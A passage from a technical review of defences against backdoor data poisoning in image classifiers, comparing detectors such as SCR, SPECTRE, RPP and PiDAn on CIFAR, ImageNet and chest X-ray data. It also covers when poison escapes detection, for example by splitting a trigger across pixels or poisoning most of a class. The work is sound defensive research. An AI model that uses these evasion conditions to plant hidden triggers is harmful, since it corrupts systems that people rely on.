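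2. Subtract the approximation to obtain a residual.
3. In each class, fit a mixture of two Gaussian groups to the residuals. One is fixed at zero and the other has an unknown mean u, and both have the identity matrix as their covariance.
4. Compare the length of u across classes. Keep only classes more than ten times the usual deviation above the median.
5. In those classes, score each example by its residual along u. Remove those that exceed a threshold, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score of the clean images. To score a clean image, approximate it from the other 29.

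Fixing one group at zero lets the defender identify the clean group, even if most of the class is poisoned. The next table gives the average share of poisoned images detected and, after the slash, the share of clean images removed. SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned images. Detection counts as zero when SCAn fails to identify the target class.

| Dataset | Attacks | Clean images for SCAn and SCR | SCAn | SPECTRE | SCR |
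|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 300 | 40.0% / 0% | 86.0% / 3.1% | 99.7% / 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 3,000 | 65.9% / 0% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 99.9% / 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 6,000 | 65.7% / 0% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SCAn did not identify the target class under TaCT on any of the three datasets. The CIFAR-10 attack used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images, as in Tang and colleagues' own successful test, but SCAn had 300 clean images instead of 1,000, and the network was different.

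In many of these attacks, most of the target class was poison, which puts SPECTRE at a disadvantage because robust estimators assume that outliers are a minority. On CIFAR-100, for example, poisoning 5% of the whole dataset adds 2,500 images to a class of 500. On the two datasets with small classes, the lowest poison fraction in a target class was 10%, in an attack on CIFAR-100 that uses correctly labelled images. Both SPECTRE and SCR removed all the poison in that attack.

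SCR can also remove a large share of the target class's clean images, even when it removes few clean images overall. On CIFAR-100, it removes 0.4% of the clean images, or about 210. If all of them come from the target class, that is more than 40% of the class's clean images. The figure is similar for Tiny ImageNet and about 20% for CIFAR-10, although the threshold is meant to remove only 1%. Yang and colleagues attribute false positives of this kind to the fitted direction, which partly follows chance patterns in the examples it was fitted to. After retraining, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time, but accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned images.

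### What the identity assumption costs

An identity covariance treats every direction as equally variable, so the score gives no extra weight to directions in which clean examples vary little. If the shift is δ and the clean covariance is Σ, scoring along δ gives a separation of

|δ|² / √(δᵀΣδ),

compared with √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) after exact whitening. The two agree when the shift lies along a single principal direction. But for a shift of 1 unit along a direction with variance 100 and 1 unit along another with variance 0.01, the separation drops from 10 to 0.2.

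The model also has to find the shift. Applied directly to the running example, it would place its second group along one of the ten directions with variance 100, where two groups fit much better than one. Subtracting the approximation is meant to remove this variation, but a weighted average of 30 images can adjust in at most 29 directions. Suppose subtraction completely removed the variation in the ten strongest directions. In case A, the variance along the shift would be 1.76, more than the 1 that the model assumes, so a second group would improve the fit. In case B, the variance would be only 0.0575, and a second group would add almost nothing.

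The experiments confirm that the approximation matters. When Yang and colleagues subtracted only the mean of the clean images, detection fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, 77.5% on CIFAR-100 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

Networks can also learn representations that better fit the assumption that classes share a covariance. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) trained networks together with a single covariance for all classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 65.2% when that covariance was a multiple of the identity and 59.6% when it was unrestricted. A defender who controls training could use such a network, though these experiments did not involve poisoned data.

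### How many clean examples a reference covariance needs

A defender can instead estimate the pooled covariance from clean examples alone. For classes that share a covariance, the table uses the earlier figure of 20 examples per dimension for a relative spectral error of 1/2.

| Data | d | Clean examples needed | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, as in SPECTRE | 4,096 | 82,000 | 8,200 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 41,000 | 41 |
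| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 512 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 512 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Running example, 200 classes | 2,000 | 40,000 | 200 |

Pooling examples across classes makes the sample requirement manageable when there are many classes, but with ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the requirement exceeds the size of the dataset. Pooling SCR's 30 references per class across CIFAR-100 would give an error of about 1 at d = 512.

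Detecting strong poison requires less accuracy. In case B, the Wang and Yao threshold falls below 5.75 with about 3,600 clean examples, or 18 per class. In case A, after reducing the data to the 100 strongest directions, about 800 are enough. A score that uses shrinkage can run on even fewer, as DUP did with 100 clean texts.

A clean set does not lower the order of magnitude, though, when the poison fraction is well below 1/√d. If only one class in 200 is poisoned, the defender can therefore use the training data, which is usually much larger than a verified clean set. A clean set is more useful when many classes may be poisoned or poison may make up half of a class.

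## Detection results on classes with hundreds of examples

In published tests on classes of 800 to 1,200 images, detectors found anywhere from none of the poison to nearly all of it. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attack and the detection method. The effect of class size can't be isolated from the studies below, because none of them tests a spectral or covariance-based detector at several class sizes with the same attack and poison fraction.

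### RPP and unequal classes

Lin and colleagues propose a detector, RPP, that estimates no covariance. It relies on the trigger dominating the network's prediction, so that random noise changes the prediction for a poisoned image less than for a clean one:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Add noise to an image three times. Each time, record the largest change in any class probability, then average the three.
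3. Do the same for 100 clean images, and flag every suspect image whose average falls among the lowest 5% of the clean values.

The next table compares RPP with two older detectors on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small patch. The researchers left one class large, shrank the other nine, and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as belonging to the large one. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found and, after the slash, the share of clean images flagged.

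| Images in each small class | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (balanced) | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| 2,500 | 55.6% / 1.2% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 500 | 35.2% / 7.3% | 50.8% / 3.8% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 50 | 29.7% / 5.3% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 100% / 9.2% |
| 25 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

The poison is in the large class, which does not shrink, so a shortage of examples there cannot explain the older detectors' decline.

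The number of poisoned images may have fallen instead. The paper does not report this number for these tests, but several of its other experiments poison 0.3% of the dataset. At that rate the attacker would add 150 images to the balanced data and 16 in each of the last two rows. The network also changes because it trains on far fewer images. In a related test, its AUROC on ordinary classification fell from 0.996 with balanced classes to 0.802 at the most extreme imbalance.

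RPP's results suggest that imbalance makes poison harder to find even when detection doesn't use class statistics. Against the adaptive patch and adaptive blend attacks, RPP found about 90% of the poison in balanced data but only 42% when the small classes had 25 images.

One experiment does put the poison in a small class, but it reports results only for RPP. With 500 clean images in the target class, RPP found 93.4% of the poison and flagged 10.1% of clean images. With 25, it found 90.0% and flagged 6.0%. The attacker poisoned 0.3% of the dataset, or 16 to 34 images in the smallest class, depending on how the other classes shrink. Poison would make up 39% to 57% of that class. Because RPP inspects the whole dataset, flagging 6% of the clean images means losing roughly 310 to 670 of them to catch 14 to 30 poisoned ones.

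A theorem limits RPP's expected false-positive rate to 6% with these settings, but several rates in the table are higher. The theorem assumes that the clean reference images behave like the clean images under inspection. The network trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images, which may make its predictions for the inspected images more stable and RPP more likely to flag them.

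### Chest X-rays

A small class is not always a problem. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both older detectors on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 4,708 small chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The target class had 1,214 clean images. The network's representations have 128 channels at what should be 7 × 7 positions. That gives 6,272 dimensions, or about 0.2 clean examples per dimension. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 square in one corner.

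This version of Activation Clustering uses the ten strongest directions of each class and flags the smaller cluster if it holds at most 35% of the images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Poisoned images | ε | Trigger success | Poison found by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
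| 235 | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| 471 | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.900 |

Clustering found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run and never flagged a clean image. It did this without whitening, so the trigger must have produced a large shift along the strongest directions.

The AUROC of spectral signatures falls as the poison increases, but nearly all of the decline comes from how Tamang computes it. Tamang converts each score to a percentile within its class and then compares images across both classes. If the poisoned images fill the top fraction ε of the target class, their average percentile is 1 − ε/2. Percentiles in the other class are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a clean image there outranks a poisoned one with probability ε/2. The measured values almost reach the limit in the last column of the table, which accounts for this effect, so spectral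 signatures ranked nearly all the poison above the clean images of the target class.

For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images in the target class and 8,192 dimensions, the same correction gives an AUROC within the class of about 0.97 for 500 poisoned images and 0.94 for 2,500. Detection was slightly worse in the larger class. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to class size, but the X-ray result shows that 1,214 examples can be enough for detection in thousands of dimensions.

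With 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, both detectors failed, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because each cluster held more than 35% of the class. Spectral signatures had an AUROC of only about 0.58 within the class. Tamang does not explain this failure, but a likely reason is that half the class was poison, so distance from the class mean could not separate the two groups, a problem that more examples would not fix.

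Clustering also raised false alarms in two of five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, flagging 1,731 images in one and 1,499 in the other.

### Hidden triggers

Spectral signatures look much worse in older tests on ImageNet. In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned images show no trigger, but their representations resemble those of images from another class that show it. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used this attack, an ordinary patch attack and TaCT (the attack with cover images described earlier), but did not break down the spectral-signature results by attack. Both teams removed the 15% of the target class with the highest scores, so the table also shows how many poisoned images a random 15% would contain.

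| Test of spectral signatures | Clean images in the class | d | Poisoned images | Found | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet, ten class pairs | 800 | 4,096 | 100 | 0 in eight pairs, 8 and 55 in the others | 15 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet, ten class pairs | 800 | 4,096 | 400 | 0 to 174, average 101 | 60 |
| Wang and colleagues, GTSRB, three class pairs | about 820 on average over all classes | 512 | 800 | 23, 105 and 215 | 120 |

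In the first test, the defence removed 135 images per class. In eight pairs, all 135 were clean, so the class lost 17% of its clean data.

The removal limit partly explains the defence's poor result in the second test. The defence removed 15% of 1,200 images, or 180, so it could find at most 45% of the poisoned images. In its best pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned. A higher limit might have let it catch many more in that pair, though in another pair it found none.

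Finding no poisoned images is worse than chance. If the top principal direction had no relation to the poison, and poisoned and clean images varied equally along it, Saha and colleagues would have found about 15 poisoned images per pair. The probability of finding none in a given pair would be below one in ten million. The poisoned images must therefore lie closer to the class mean along that direction than clean images do. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that poisoned representations tend to vary less than clean ones.

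Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to weak separation between the poisoned and clean images. But PiDAn, the detector that Wang and colleagues propose, found most of the poison in a similar setup with the same class size, so their poisoned images at least were separable. It works as follows:

1. Centre the class on the mean of some clean test images and scale every representation to length 1.
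2. Find the principal directions that together explain 95% of the variance, and remove them.
3. Score each image by its coordinate along the strongest remaining direction.
4. Split the scores into two clusters and treat the smaller one as poison.

On ImageNet, PiDAn found 95.8% of the hidden-trigger poison and removed 4.4% of the clean images. On GTSRB, it found 97.7% of the poison and removed 12.0% of the clean images. Results for the other two attacks were similar. The poison was therefore detectable in low-variance directions, which SPECTRE's dimension reduction can discard.

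One result seems to contradict this. Wang and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine with the true labels on GTSRB, and it classified only 68% to 77% of the images correctly. PiDAn's score is nearly linear, so a linear classifier with access to the full representation should do at least as well as PiDAn. Wang and colleagues may have given the support vector machine only the top principal components, as they did for a related plot in the paper.

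PiDAn has trouble detecting infected classes when fewer images are poisoned. With about 40 poisoned images for 800 clean ones, its test gave a value of about 2, below its threshold of 3, although the trigger worked 65% of the time on ImageNet. Detection also got worse with fewer clean test images. For the patch attack on ImageNet, PiDAn identified every infected class with 80 clean images, but only 81% with eight.

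### SPECTRE at one class size

Hayase and colleagues kept the target class at 5,000 clean images and changed the attack. The table gives the number of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed for nine class pairs.

| Original class → target class | One pixel, 125 poisoned | Three pixels, 125 poisoned | Three pixels, 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → truck | 124 | 47 | 374 |
| Automobile → horse | 125 | 122 | 498 |
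| Bird → dog | 119 | 27 | 375 |
| Cat → ship | 125 | 113 | 482 |
| Deer → automobile | 125 | 0 | 461 |
| Dog → cat | 118 | 1 | 400 |
| Frog → bird | 122 | 0 | 300 |
| Horse → airplane | 125 | 108 | 489 |
| Ship → frog | 123 | 119 | 428 |

SPECTRE removes 187 images when it expects 125 poisoned ones, so the number of clean images lost ranges from 62 to 187.

The number of poisoned images found for deer and automobiles falls from 125 to 0 between the first two columns of results, although class size, dimension and poison fraction are the same in both. Splitting the poison among three pixels leaves only about 42 images with each pixel, which weakens the signal in any single direction. With 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE found most of the poison in every pair. This could be because more poison adds more variance, or because the network learns the trigger better and separates the poisoned images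 further from the clean ones, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

SPECTRE removed 22 clean images and no poisoned ones in each of the eight attacks that Hayase and colleagues tried with only 15 poisoned images. The small sample may be part of the reason. If the defender keeps 100 dimensions and knows the clean covariance exactly, the detection threshold described earlier implies that 15 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones are detectable only if the separation exceeds about 6.9. In a class 100 times larger with the same poison fraction, 2.2 would be enough. But these triggers worked at most 1.8% of the time, so the network had probably learned little that would separate poisoned images from clean ones at any sample size.

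SPECTRE can also succeed on a class of 500 examples, as it did against the CIFAR-100 attack described earlier, in which 10% of the target class was poisoned.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The closest existing comparison is RPP's test on small target classes, but it changes the poison fraction and the network along with the class size, and it leaves out covariance methods. A controlled test would train one network on poisoned data, freeze it, and draw smaller and smaller samples from the target class. Freezing the network would keep the separation constant, and drawing clean and poisoned images in the same proportion each time would keep ε constant.

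The main difficulty is estimating the true clean covariance accurately, which requires many more clean images than dimensions. One option is to merge the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 into a single class of 30,000 images and use a network with 512-dimensional representations. Setting aside 20,000 clean images would give a reference covariance with a relative spectral error of about 0.35. The remaining 10,000 would be enough for samples of 500 to 10,000 images with 5% poison. The merged class is less Gaussian than a single animal class, so the researcher should repeat the test on artificial Gaussian data, where the covariance is known exactly.

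For each sample, the researcher would score the images in four ways and compare how much poison each finds at the same false-positive rate:

1. **Use the reference covariance and the known shift between the means.** If this fails, the attack leaves too little separation for any linear score, whatever the sample size.
2. **Use the reference covariance, but search for the shift in the sample.** Any further loss comes from having too few examples to find the direction.
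3. **Estimate the covariance from the sample's clean images.** This adds the sampling error in the covariance.
4. **Estimate it robustly from the whole sample, poison included.** This adds the damage that the poison does to the estimate, along with any error from the robust method itself.

The table uses the running example to show how far apart these results could be. It gives the class size at which the shift should begin to stand out in 2,000 dimensions at ε = 5%. The second row assumes a separate clean set as large as the class, because the available formula requires one.

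| Covariance used for whitening | Case A (separation 4) | Case B (separation 10) |
|---|---|---|
| True clean covariance | about 3,500 | about 90 |
| Estimate from an equally large clean set | about 14,200 | about 3,000 |

At 500 examples, case A fails even with the true covariance, so a better covariance estimator would not be enough. Case B fails only because of the estimate. (The figure of 90 is rough, since such a class would contain only four or five poisoned examples.)

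The researcher should then retrain the network for each class size and compare the results with those from the frozen network, to see whether, and how much, a smaller class changes what the network learns about the trigger. A version with a fixed number of poisoned images would also help, because an attacker may need a certain number for the trigger to work, and that number is a larger share of a small class. For example, the 250 images that made a one-pixel trigger work about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 would be a third of a class with 500 clean images.
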